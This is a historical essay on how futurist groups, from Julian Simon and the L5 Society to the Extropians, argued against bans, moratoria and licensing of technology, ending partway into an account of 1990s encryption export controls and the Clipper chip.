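# Transhumanist and Extropian opposition to restricting technology, and its descendants in AI optimism

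## Limits to growth and the first organised objections, 1970–1988

Since the 1970s a loose succession of futurist groups, many of them Californian, has argued that people should develop powerful technologies and that attempts to ban, pause or license them will fail or do harm. The best organised were the Extropians, who gathered around the magazine *Extropy* from 1988. They and related groups applied this argument to space, encryption, nanotechnology and biotechnology, and people now make much the same argument in the politics of artificial intelligence. Some of them inherited it, while others seem to have reached it independently. Several of the people who most want AI development stopped also came from these circles.

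These groups opposed containment, meaning the restriction of a technology's development or spread by law or social pressure. A ban forbids an activity, while a moratorium suspends it for a fixed term or until some condition is met. A licensing system restricts the activity to those an authority approves. Export controls limit who abroad may have a technology without restricting it at home. Social pressure can restrict a technology without any law, as when a profession refuses to do a certain kind of experiment. AI researchers also use "containment" to mean the technical confinement of a running system, for instance in a sandbox with no network connection, which a person can support while opposing every law on AI.

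Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Accelerationism calls for intensifying the technological and economic forces of capitalism instead of restraining them. Techno-optimism is the belief that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that societies should speed it up. None of these views entails the others, and transhumanism has no fixed politics. Hughes (2002) points out in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that classical liberals, social democrats and communists have all hoped to improve humanity through science. Transhumanism alone therefore does not explain the hostility to restricting technology, which came partly from what the early futurists were reacting against.

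### The Limits to Growth

The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants, asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study where world growth was heading. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a short book reporting the results, became a bestseller. The team built a computer model that linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and the stock of nonrenewable resources through feedback loops with long delays, and ran it to the year 2100.

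The "standard run" assumed that people would keep behaving as they had for a century, and that in 1970 the earth held a 250-year supply of every resource at that year's rate of use. In the run, population and industry grow exponentially. As mines run down, obtaining resources takes more capital and leaves less for investment. Eventually investment can't replace plant as fast as it wears out, and the industrial base collapses. Farming and services collapse with it, because they depend on its fertiliser, pesticides and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, because births respond slowly, and then falls as food and health care fail.

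The Limits to Growth devoted a chapter to the objection that technology would lift the limits. Meadows and colleagues had already tried doubling the resource stock in their computer model, and pollution ended growth instead. Adding recycling that cut the need for virgin materials to a quarter gave the same result. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, growth continued until farmland ran out. When they then doubled crop yields, industry grew so much that it cancelled out the pollution controls. Even with perfect birth control added, growth ended before 2100 in three simultaneous crises. They concluded that no package of technical improvements avoids collapse while population and capital grow freely, and they urged a deliberate move to a steady state, which they called global equilibrium. They also stressed that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", since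 the model left out how people would change their behaviour once things went wrong.

The results of those runs depend heavily on how the model treats technology. Each improvement is applied once, in 1975, as a fixed factor, while industry keeps compounding, so a fourfold gain offsets only two doublings of output. Under that assumption, an end to growth follows almost from arithmetic alone. If improvement itself compounds, or speeds up when things get scarce, growth need not end. The dispute continues. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared later data with four scenarios from a recalibrated version and called the model "still prescient".

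*The Limits to Growth* criticised growth rather than any particular invention, and it was one of several works giving similar warnings. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, advocated population control, according to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). Ehrlich co-founded the campaign group Zero Population Growth the same year, according to *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026). In 1980 the *Global 2000* report to President Carter repeated many of the warnings. Libertarians grouped these warnings together. Reason's *Missing Link in the Resource Equation* placed *The Limits to Growth* and *The Population Bomb* in a "steady stream of doomsday books", and added that the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had further damaged public confidence in high technology.

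### Julian Simon's reply

The economist Julian Simon attacked the premise that resources form a fixed stock. In his *Science* article *Resources, Population, Environment* (1980), he argued that arable land was increasing, that food and energy were becoming less scarce, and that additional people probably raise living standards in the long run by raising productivity. In *Resources and Population*, a 1996 essay for physicists, he argued that growing population and income push up the price of a resource, which leads people to look for new supplies and substitutes. Most of them fail, but he held that the discoveries of the few who succeed leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. In the second edition of *The Ultimate Resource*, in a passage later quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2011), Simon wrote that natural resources "are not finite in any meaningful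 economic sense".

Simon offered to bet on it, and Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and put $200 on each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* dates the contract to 6 October 1980 and Ehrlich's cheque, for $576.07, to 11 October 1990.

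Accounts differ on how far the basket's price fell. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) treats the $576 as a drop from $1,000, while Human Progress gives a real fall of 36 per cent. The 36 per cent figure looks right. Tin and tungsten lost more than 60 per cent, copper about 20, and the other two very little, so the average fall was in the thirties. The $576 is also 36 per cent of $1,600, which is roughly what $1,000 in 1980 was worth in 1990 dollars.

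Ehrlich did not change his mind. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *Limits*, reported his retort that Simon was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says on the way down that things are going well so far. This was fair enough as a comment on the bet, because ten years of metal prices prove very little. When Our World in Data reran the wager for every decade since 1900, each side won about half the time. The longer record supports Simon more. Real prices of the five metals have hardly moved in more than a century, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

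Metal prices, however, bear on only one of the limits in the MIT model. In the runs with plentiful resources, pollution did the damage. Simon's mechanism works through prices, and clean air has no price unless somebody imposes one. Simon could point to falling air and water pollution in rich countries, but much of that decline followed clean-air and clean-water laws, which makes it harder to use his argument against regulation in general. He was also less dismissive of warnings than some of his admirers. In the 1996 essay, he allowed that people who warn of real trouble help, and objected to false alarms.

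### FM-2030 and the up-wing

Simon based his argument on price series, while the Iranian-American futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who taught at the New School in New York in the 1960s, argued from temperament. Esfandiary took the name FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. He used the word "transhuman" for people who were already becoming something more than human.

His 1973 book *Upwingers: A Futurist Manifesto* proposed a new political axis. He argued that left and right disagree about how to live within the human predicament but both accept the predicament, so conservatives, liberals and radicals are all "down-wing". Up-wingers accept "no human predicament as permanent", not even death. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a hostile but careful account, Thomas objects that a politics with no fixed circumstances has nothing to reason from. Thomas also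 argues that any talk of enhancement requires a judgement about what counts as better, which technology cannot supply.

The objection seems right but incomplete. *Upwingers* classified people more than it argued with them. It let readers see restriction as resignation, so that anyone who wanted to halt a technology became a defender of the status quo, whatever their other politics. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later moved the axis closer to everyday policy by placing transhumanists at the "up" end and, at the "down" end, environmentalists who favour the precautionary principle, which holds that protection may come before proof of harm. Thomas also notes that Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* still lists "limits to growth" among its enemies.

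### The L5 Society and the Moon Treaty

Unlike Simon and FM-2030, the L5 Society had the organisation to fight a particular restriction. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, had proposed in 1974 that people build colonies in space. According to Simberg, O'Neill's 1977 book planned large spinning habitats made from lunar material, which would pay their way by beaming solar power to Earth. Most industry would leave the planet, and the Earth would become something like a nature park. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small technology firm in Tucson, Arizona, founded the society in August 1975 and named it after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony might sit. Its stated goal was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony.

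According to the fullest history of the group, Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986), several of its leaders came out of the environmental, feminist and anti-war movements, so it was not simply a revolt against environmentalism. One later officer had worked for Zero Population Growth before finding it "negative". They accepted that the Earth was finite and proposed settling space. One of their slogans was "Declare the Earth a wilderness area". In October 1975 some of them went to a conference on limits to growth near Houston, where the physicist J. Peter Vajk presented space colonies as a solution and met little interest. There they made contact with the futurist Herman Kahn, who later edited *The Resourceful Earth* (1984) with Simon. According to the University of Oregon's *Notes on Julian L. Simon and Herman Kahn*, that book called *Global 2000* "dead wrong". The group was also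 supported by Timothy Leary, the psychologist and champion of psychedelic drugs, who wanted space migration, higher intelligence and longer life together.

The fight was over the Moon Treaty, which a United Nations committee had negotiated through the 1970s. Fukushima and Akiyama (2026), in *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?*, identify a handful of articles as the focus of the bargaining. The colonists cared most about the part that made the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and, as L5 News (1982) summarised it, called for an international regime to share out those resources once mining became feasible. The treaty contained no explicit ban or moratorium, but its opponents feared it would work as one because nobody would invest under rules that did not yet exist. In L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980), Congressman John Breaux warned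 that governments had already used the phrase "common heritage" to impose a moratorium on seabed mining. The lawyer Arthur Dula made the same comparison in a law review, arguing that the treaty would "chill and hinder" commercial use of space.

Keith Henson's fundraising appeal in L5 News, *Bulletin from the Moon Treaty Front* (1980), declared that the space colonists had gone "to war with the United Nations of Earth". It charged that the Moon Treaty prohibited private property, allowed warrantless searches of space structures and gave settlers no civil rights. Henson compared terrestrial diplomats writing rules for space to fish setting the terms on which amphibians might colonise the land. The comparison implies that rule-makers cannot know what the activity they regulate will become, and that the people it would benefit do not yet exist to object. This argument recurs in later disputes.

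In August 1979 Carolyn Henson telephoned Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who was already lobbying against the seabed provisions of the draft Law of the Sea treaty. He told her that about $100,000 would be enough to defeat the Moon Treaty. The society's board was split but voted to fight. The science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle reportedly thought the cause was lost, and the lawyer Edward Finch supported the treaty. On 6 September Ratiner put the society's case to a House subcommittee (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). Two young members, Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, briefed congressional staff, while others wrote letters and made telephone calls. By the end of November the campaign had cost close to $50,000, of which the society had raised about a third.

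In November, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took the decisive step of sending the Secretary of State a letter, drafted by Ratiner, urging him not to sign the treaty. The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 5 December 1979 with American support, but the State Department suspended action on signing. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) reported that at Senate hearings the following July, the department's legal adviser conceded that the United States would not sign before 1981. The treaty came into force in 1984 without the United States, which has never signed it. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) now lists 17 parties. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, the first state to leave any UN space treaty, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*.

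L5's leaders called this the first major political victory of the new space movement, but Michaud gives them much less credit. Members of Congress and Ratiner opposed the treaty mainly because they did not want its language to strengthen the case for restricting seabed mining. One L5 veteran called the society "the tail on a very large dog". Industry also campaigned against the treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space* describes newspaper advertisements in which the conglomerate United Technologies accused the treaty of "socializing the moon". Hardly anyone in Washington was defending it. The other major spacefaring states also stayed out, which cannot be explained by lobbying in Washington.

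The society supplied a paid advocate in the autumn when the administration was preparing to sign, and having the society as a client made the advocate more believable. Ratiner told Michaud that it helped to speak for citizens who cared about a principle and had no money at stake. L5 plausibly hastened a refusal that would have come anyway, though nobody can test that.

A few months later the society lobbied, without success, for $5.5 million of federal money to study solar power satellites. Its members objected to rules that would close off space, not to government as such, and were happy for the state to pay for opening it. Surveys did find an unusually high share of libertarians among them, and when a congressman told the 1984 conference that L5 was "5 percent Democrat, 5 percent Republican, and 90 percent anarchist", the audience cheered.

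Several of these people were later involved in nanotechnology or with the Extropians. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology a public subject, and he and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for it. Gayle Pergamit, a space commercialisation advocate who credited the treaty's defeat with preserving private enterprise in space, later wrote a nanotechnology book with Drexler and Peterson. Robert Freitas, who wrote a 1970s manual called *Lobbying for Space*, moved on to medical nanotechnology. Keith Henson became a regular on the Extropians' email list, and Drexler spoke at their first conference in 1994. Hughes records that FM-2030 befriended the Californian Extropians. Max More, who co-founded *Extropy*, put *The Ultimate Resource* and *The Resourceful Earth* on the movement's reading list.

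## The Extropians: principles, members and politics, 1988–1999

Max More, who put Julian Simon on the Extropians' reading list, grew up in Bristol in the 1970s as Max O'Connor. He remembered the decade as a miserable one when "everyone thought the world was going to end". According to the *Observer* cover story *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), he went from superhero comics to science fiction, anarchism, free-market economics and life extension, which all seemed to him to be about overcoming limits. He became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes its clients when they die in the hope that later medicine can revive them. After Oxford he began a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California, where he met a fellow graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. Hughes reports that O'Connor chose the name More as a constant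 reminder to keep improving.

### A magazine, a mailing list and an institute

More and Bell printed fifty copies of the first *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), an essay by an AI researcher who knew several members. Sixteen more issues had appeared by 1996. The contents listed in Reboil's *Extropy* vary widely. Bell's "Love as a Contractual Relation" appeared within an issue or two of articles on neural networks and nanotechnology, the proposed construction of objects atom by atom. The fifth issue had three anarchist pieces, including More's "Deep Anarchy". Simon wrote for the magazine twice.

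Sources disagree about when the Extropy Institute began. *The Subculture*, a chapter of a book on the origins of digital money, and Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* both give 1990, and *The Subculture* names FM-2030 as a third founder. Primary sources point to 1992. More (1997), writing as the institute's president in *Extropy Institute*, gave 1992 as the founding year. The magazine announced the launch in its ninth issue, and the eighth was not due until autumn 1991. A copy of the Extropian Principles on Lifeboat's own website is dated 7 August 1992 and gives More's title as the institute's executive director. *The Subculture* is unreliable on at least one other point. It counts the physicist Richard Feynman among the magazine's subscribers, but he died in February 1988, months before the first issue.

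The organization was small. One of its founders recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students had started it with no money. In 1995 its headquarters was an upstairs office in More's apartment in Marina del Rey. Members met mainly on the email list, which began in 1991. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers by 1997. He remembered that newcomers could read the list free for thirty days and then had to pay. He knew of no other list that charged, and he admired the consistency.

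The institute held its first conference, Extro 1, in Sunnyvale in 1994, with the roboticist Hans Moravec as the main speaker. More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997) records that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave the keynote at the second conference in June 1995. Eric Drexler spoke to 165 people at the third in August 1997. At the institute's 1999 convention, More announced that "we will no longer tolerate the tyranny of aging and death", a line that CGS's *Advocates for transhuman* later quoted against him.

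Some of this was play. Members greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!" and a handshake that ended with both arms in the air. In *Re: Extropian handshake* (2001), a veteran of the early gatherings called the handshake very silly and recalled that some members had proposed a sixth principle, "Earn Fun". This playfulness is useful context for the more grandiose slogans, although the political argument behind them was serious.

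### The Principles before 1998

More published the first *Extropian Principles* in the summer of 1990 and kept revising them for more than a decade. The best-known early text, version 2.6, is dated 1995 on one surviving copy and January 1996 on the copy he posted to the list. Members remembered its five principles by the phrase "Best do it so". *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0 (More, 1998), expanded them to seven. An institute statement from November 1997 shows an intermediate stage.

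| Version 2.6, 1995–96 | Institute statement, 1997 | Version 3.0, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Boundless Improvement | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Dynamic Optimism | Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Spontaneous Order | Open Society |
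| | Self-Ownership | Self-Direction |
| | | Rational Thinking |

The word "extropy" was a metaphor, so nothing in the Extropian case rests on physics. A *Star Trek* novel had used the word in 1983, and More and Bell adopted it as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined it as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". When More posted this to the list, a member named Lyle Burkhead asked what units it was measured in. More (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, replied that a short definition could not explain the concept in depth. By the following March he had changed "measure" to "extent", and *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) stated that extropy was not a real entity or force but "only a metaphor" for whatever helps people flourish.

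**Boundless Expansion** called for more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the settlement of space. It also called for removing "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits", thus grouping legislation with ageing. More adopted Simon's argument about prices and natural resources, concluded that growth never needs to be restrained, and attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe". In version 3.0 he kept the argument but dropped the attack, replaced "market price system" with "an effective economic system", and added that Extropians should avoid both complacency and recklessness.

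**Self-Transformation** meant improving one's own body, mind and character by any means that worked, including meditation, drugs and, eventually, links between brains and computers. This principle was the most directly relevant to regulation, because More held that people who experiment on themselves should judge the risks themselves. In version 2.6 he promised to resist anyone who used "the institutionalized coercion of the State" to impose a judgement of what was safe.

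**Dynamic Optimism** was a rule about conduct, under which an optimist acknowledges a problem and then works on it. More distinguished it from faith, which he thought made people passive because they expected God or the state to rescue them. He mentioned that some Extropians expected a Singularity, a break in history after which nobody can foresee what life will be like, usually because someone has created greater-than-human intelligence. In version 3.0 he renamed the principle Practical Optimism and left out the Singularity.

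**Intelligent Technology** contains the cautious passages. "We favor careful and cautious development of powerful technologies," More wrote, but he immediately added that Extropians would neither stifle progress nor "cringe before the unfamiliar". That sentence appears in both versions, and in 1998 he added another: "We do not pursue technological advance for its own sake." These lines show that the Extropians did not treat technology as good in itself, which critics overlook when they describe the Extropians as simply wanting everything as fast as possible. But More left developers to decide how much care to take. He named no technology that should be delayed and no body that could impose a delay.

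### Dispersed knowledge and the case against control

The fifth principle, **Spontaneous Order**, gave the reason for leaving such decisions to individuals. The term is Friedrich Hayek's, for useful order that arises from many free choices without a central planner, as languages and market prices do. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) contrasted it with constructed order, such as a car, a computer program or the legal structure of a company. He thought both kinds useful, but argued that only spontaneous order can become more complex than a planner can understand. Spontaneous order still needs rules, which in a market are self-ownership and private property, with compensation for theft, assault and fraud. More left open whether enforcing them required a state.

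He then gave several reasons why a planner must fail. People may refuse to share what they know. Those who are willing may be unable to, because much skill is tacit, and a good producer often cannot explain how she deals with her customers. Even if people could explain everything, no planner could process it all. And even if one could, the economy would have changed by the time officials had compiled and corrected their figures. Prices avoid the problem because they give each person the information that matters to her, and nobody has to understand the whole economy.

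More extended this reasoning from economics to technology. He argued that a government that can't plan industry well would do no better at planning how people change themselves. People who try different drugs, implants or ways of living will discover things that would otherwise go unnoticed, and a free society gives them reasons to share what they find. On this view, a ban prevents the trials that might have shown it to be a mistake. He therefore wanted to abolish the laws on self-experimentation, and first of all the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines, which he blamed for many thousands of premature deaths a year. The only limit he accepted was that nobody should interfere with other people's development.

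*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, the institute's question-and-answer page by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, included David Krieger's evolutionary version of the argument. Evolution needs variation and then selection. Krieger argued that conservatives dislike the variation, while modern liberals dislike the selection because they won't let any person or idea fail. Like FM-2030's up-wing axis, this put left and right on the same side and the Extropians alone on the other.

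More offered substitutes for regulators. Robin Hanson, later an economist, had proposed a betting market on disputed scientific questions, in which careless forecasters would lose money and the odds would give policymakers an honest consensus. More also expected computer networks to make everyone's past conduct easy to check, so that boycotts could partly replace law. Longer lives would also help, because players in repeated games cooperate more when they expect to meet again, and someone who plans to live for centuries has a great deal to lose from a reputation for fraud.

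The knowledge argument is strong against central planning but much weaker against prohibition. A planner has to know what everyone should do, but a regulator can ban a poison knowing only that it is a poison. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that a ban on certain poisonous substances was fully compatible with competition. More needed two further assumptions to argue from Hayek for abolishing the FDA: that the person taking the risk is the one who suffers if it goes wrong, and that any error will be small enough for others to survive and learn from. Both assumptions hold for someone taking an untested memory drug, but neither holds for an engineered virus.

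More's choice of the FDA as a target also weakens his argument somewhat, because the agency helps researchers learn which treatments work. Since 1962 American law has required drug makers to show in controlled trials that their products are effective, and those trials produce far better evidence than a thousand enthusiasts dosing themselves would. More still had a real grievance, because the FDA delays treatments and the people who die waiting for them are easy to overlook.

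Some members doubted that spontaneous order belonged among the principles. In August 1996 Sarah Marr objected on the list that not every spontaneous order is a good one. Forste (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, answered that the term made sense only to readers who knew the tradition it came from, mostly Hayek's. Max More agreed that the definition did not require such orders to be desirable, but held that they were especially valuable for economies and whole societies. In another post, he conceded that free markets may not choose the best result but insisted that no other known system does better. He added that he could see no way of telling what a good result is except through the free choices of people contracting with one another. This undermines his claim, because if a good outcome just means whatever free contracts produce, markets are superior by definition rather than as a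 matter of evidence.

### From Spontaneous Order to Open Society

Two years later More replaced the principle in *Extropian Principles 3.0*. He announced the first draft to the list on 4 September 1998, and the finished text carries a 1998 copyright (More, 1998). He told members he wanted to "slightly tone down the style so that it feels more sober". Hughes dates the change to 2000, perhaps because he used a later copy.

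Version 3.0 also changed the politics of the principles. In version 2.6 More had written that humanity was "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of distributed power coordinated by the market. Version 3.0 removed democracy from the list of things to outgrow and dropped the phrase "free market". It also narrowed the Extropians' scepticism of "political solutions" to "coercive political solutions". More described law and government as means to happiness and progress, and declared no attachment to any particular economic structure. He wrote that Extropians could pursue their goals in many kinds of open society, but not in theocracies or under authoritarian or totalitarian rule.

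The new name, Open Society, came from Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that knowledge grows by exposing mistakes and that societies should therefore reform their institutions piece by piece. Hayek and Popper are both on More's reading list, but they give different tests. For Hayek, the test is who holds the relevant knowledge, which is nearly always the person on the spot, while for Popper it is whether people can notice an error and reverse it. A regulator can pass Popper's test if critics are free to attack its decisions and voters can undo them, and a law with an expiry date is itself a kind of experiment. A social democrat could therefore have accepted Open Society, but hardly Spontaneous Order, and Hughes fairly calls the newer principle "much more moderately libertarian".

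The two added principles, **Self-Direction** and **Rational Thinking**, introduced less new material, since More moved much of their text from Self-Transformation. One passage, identical in both versions, states that coercion, whether for the good of the whole or for the individual's own protection, "is unacceptable to us". A safety regulator who might have been tolerable under Open Society was therefore still illegitimate under Self-Direction, and More did not say which principle should take priority. The reading list also changed little. Its first ten titles still included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a stateless society.

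More softened the text further in version 3.11. In 1998 he had called the coercive suppression of bad ideas "more dangerous" than the ideas themselves, but by 2003 he wrote only that it "can be as dangerous". He now opposed "unnecessary hierarchy" rather than rigid hierarchies in general. He wrote that careful development of powerful technologies "makes sense", but he still did not propose anyone to enforce it.

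### Who the members were

The members McClellan met in Los Angeles and the Bay Area included programmers, philosophy graduates and researchers. Regina Pancake made props for science fiction films and had come to the group through cronyics after a car crash. Romana Machado debugged Apple's Newton handheld computer, modelled lingerie and had written a free program for hiding secret messages inside other data. Sasha Chislenko, whom Goertzel knew well, designed systems that recommend products based on other people's ratings. He had left the Soviet Union illegally and came away convinced that government was almost entirely evil. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, later among the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, were also on the list, and More thanked Bostrom for comments on version 3.0.

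The only figures on members' opinions come from polls that the list held in February and March 2002, which Hughes reports. Of those who answered, 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist, 18 per cent chose "US-style liberal to left", 5 per cent were conservatives or moderates, 7 per cent were apolitical and 15 per cent picked "other". Hughes says that most of the last group wanted a minimal state, which would raise the anti-government share to around 70 per cent, but his footnote gives no basis for this. More than 80 per cent of respondents were men and more than half were under thirty. Thirty per cent earned less than $10,000 a year, many of them presumably students, and 24 per cent earned $100,000 or more.

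The pollsters also asked when to expect "the next major breakthrough or shakeup that will radically reshape the future of humanity". The average answer was 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event. The question was broad enough to include a medical discovery, so 2017 was not the Extropians' date for the Singularity, though readers sometimes take it as one. The institute's FAQ gave about 2035 as the most common guess for the Singularity's near edge. It reached a similar date by estimating when hardware would match the brain, without addressing how anyone would write the software. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits a second. For the cost of hiring one engineer in 1998, you could buy about a hundred computers with a combined 2 × 10¹² bits a second. That leaves a gap of 50,000 times, and if performance for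 the price doubles every two years, sixteen doublings close it in 32 years.

The polls are good evidence that most active members were libertarians, but they don't support more precise conclusions. People chose whether to answer, and Hughes does not report how many did. Active members of an argumentative list are also probably more committed than the average reader of the magazine. The date matters too, because by 2002 transhumanists who were less libertarian could join the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had organised from 1997 as a politically broader group. Their departure would have raised the libertarian share of those who stayed. But Hughes also noticed more non-libertarian voices on the list in the later 1990s than before, so a poll in 1992 might have found an even larger majority.

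These libertarians did little lobbying, unlike the L5 Society, which had fought a treaty in Washington. They wrote about leaving existing societies to start new ones. The magazine had articles on ocean colonies and on a future free community called Extropia, and More suggested in 1991 that designing and building a society in space might occupy them for the next few centuries. Natasha Vita-More, an artist who married More, did win a local election in Los Angeles in 1992, running for the Green Party on a transhumanist platform. She left halfway through her term because she found the Greens too far left and too neurotic about the environment.

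### Critics and replies

The conferences and a 1994 article in *Wired* brought the group attention, and cultural critics soon criticized it. Paulina Borsook, who wrote for *Wired*, debated More on the magazine's website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. She later extended the criticism to Silicon Valley as a whole in her book *Cyberselfish*. Mark Dery, in *Escape Velocity*, saw "body-loathing" in people who hoped to leave their bodies and live in a computer.

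More had answered versions of both complaints in the *Observer*. "I like my body a great deal," he told McClellan. He saw uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, as a way to get a better body with a more effective brain. He denied that the Extropians were elitists, saying that anyone could join and that the benefits would in the long run trickle down to everybody. The first reply is reasonable as far as it goes. The second rests on an economic prediction that Goertzel, who shared much of the Extropians' enthusiasm for technology, thought plausible but wrong. They wrote so little in support of it that he wondered how seriously they took it.

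More argued that people can pollute the air and sea without paying because nobody owns them, and that private ownership would stop this. He said people who expect to live for centuries have a selfish reason to care, since they will have to live with the damage themselves. Goertzel recalled Chislenko saying, only half in jest, that air should have a price and that those who couldn't pay it should suffocate. The proposal has a problem even without that conclusion, because somebody would have to divide up the atmosphere, measure what each factory puts into it and punish trespassers, and an agency that did so would look much like an environmental regulator.

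Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, criticized the Extropians' philosophy in *Getting Deeper into the Topspin*, an unfinished companion to an editorial in *Spin* magazine. He contrasted "Extropians" with "Stewards" and argued that Extropians treat everything that exists as information. On that view, you can make a mind immortal by backing it up. An economy is also the same kind of thing as a person, and perhaps more deserving, so someone who holds the view can let the poor suffer for the sake of whatever the economy is evolving into. Lanier objected that information doesn't exist by itself. Someone needs the right cultural background to recognize information in a machine, so a Martian would see no difference between a Macintosh and a toaster.

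Lanier used the label very broadly, and his examples include the Republican politician Newt Gingrich and the management writer Peter Drucker. The label is mostly unfair to More, who wrote that a market has no purpose of its own and is useful because people can pursue their purposes within it. It fits Moravec much better. In 1993, Dery asked Moravec about the social and economic effects of the robots he foresaw. Moravec called these effects largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He added that failed projects and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". When Dery said he would not equate failed lines of reptiles with people at the bottom of the social ladder, Moravec replied, "But I would."

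Extropians could not easily disown this. Hughes describes Moravec as a member of the institute's board, and *Mind Children*, his book on the future of robots, was among the first ten titles on the reading list. Goertzel thought Moravec had been playing devil's advocate. More's picture of the future was kinder. He compared the ideal Extropian to Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, the superior human being of the future, but insisted that such a person would not plunder and would "exude benevolence". Goertzel called the tension between these two attitudes the movement's core weakness and also a main source of its energy. The two attitudes also lead to different arguments about restricting technology. More defended technology by its benefits to people, so evidence that a particular technology would harm them should have counted against it. Such evidence is no objection for someone who thinks that what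 matters is whatever survives.

In the mid-1990s Goertzel suggested to members of the list that compassion might be a universal ethical value, one that even very different minds would share. He got some insults and some rebuttals in the style of Ayn Rand, and then the members returned to their earlier discussion.

Hughes's criticism was political, and he had a stake in the dispute. After presenting a first draft of his paper, he took a leading part in reorganising the World Transhumanist Association, and some Extropians suspected him of trying to use it to promote left-wing politics. He argued that they defended liberty at the expense of equality and solidarity, and so left themselves without allies. When members raised possible catastrophes on the list, others usually dismissed them as easy to fix or worth accepting. Belief in the Singularity made this worse in his view because, like the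 Second Coming, it required no collective action. Hughes wanted the technologies too, but he thought a frightened public would accept them only if accountable state regulators tested them for safety and made sure they were shared fairly. Such regulation might slow innovation at first but speed it up later. He compared this to trade unions, which resist automation less when their members can count on retraining and a safety net.

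## Encryption, the Internet and the wider case against control, 1991–1999

The Extropians seldom lobbied, but in the 1990s several of them joined a fight against restrictions on encryption, and their side largely won. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and armies kept most of the best methods to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message that only the private key's owner can unlock, so two people can write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. A year later three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a working system called RSA.

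### Export controls

Americans could encrypt whatever they liked within the United States, but the State Department listed encryption products as munitions, so exporting one required an arms-export licence. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that supports strong encryption, reports that the department refused most applications for software with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find as a 40-bit one. The export controls were meant to keep foreign messages readable by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts them.

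The controls affected Americans too. Many companies could not afford to maintain a strong version for the domestic market and a weak one for export, so they sold everyone the weak one. Officials also treated posting a program on the Internet as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011), who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that the police could still tap. The government persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy a large number of the devices. AT&T recalled the original model, which soon disappeared from the market.

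The White House announced the new chip, called Clipper, on 16 April 1993. It relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which somebody other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, a summary by a computer scientist who came to support the plan, explained the steps:

1. Each chip has a serial number, N, and its own secret 80-bit key, U. The people who program the chip make U by combining two numbers, U1 and U2, and give one to each of two escrow agencies. Neither agency can work out U from its own half.
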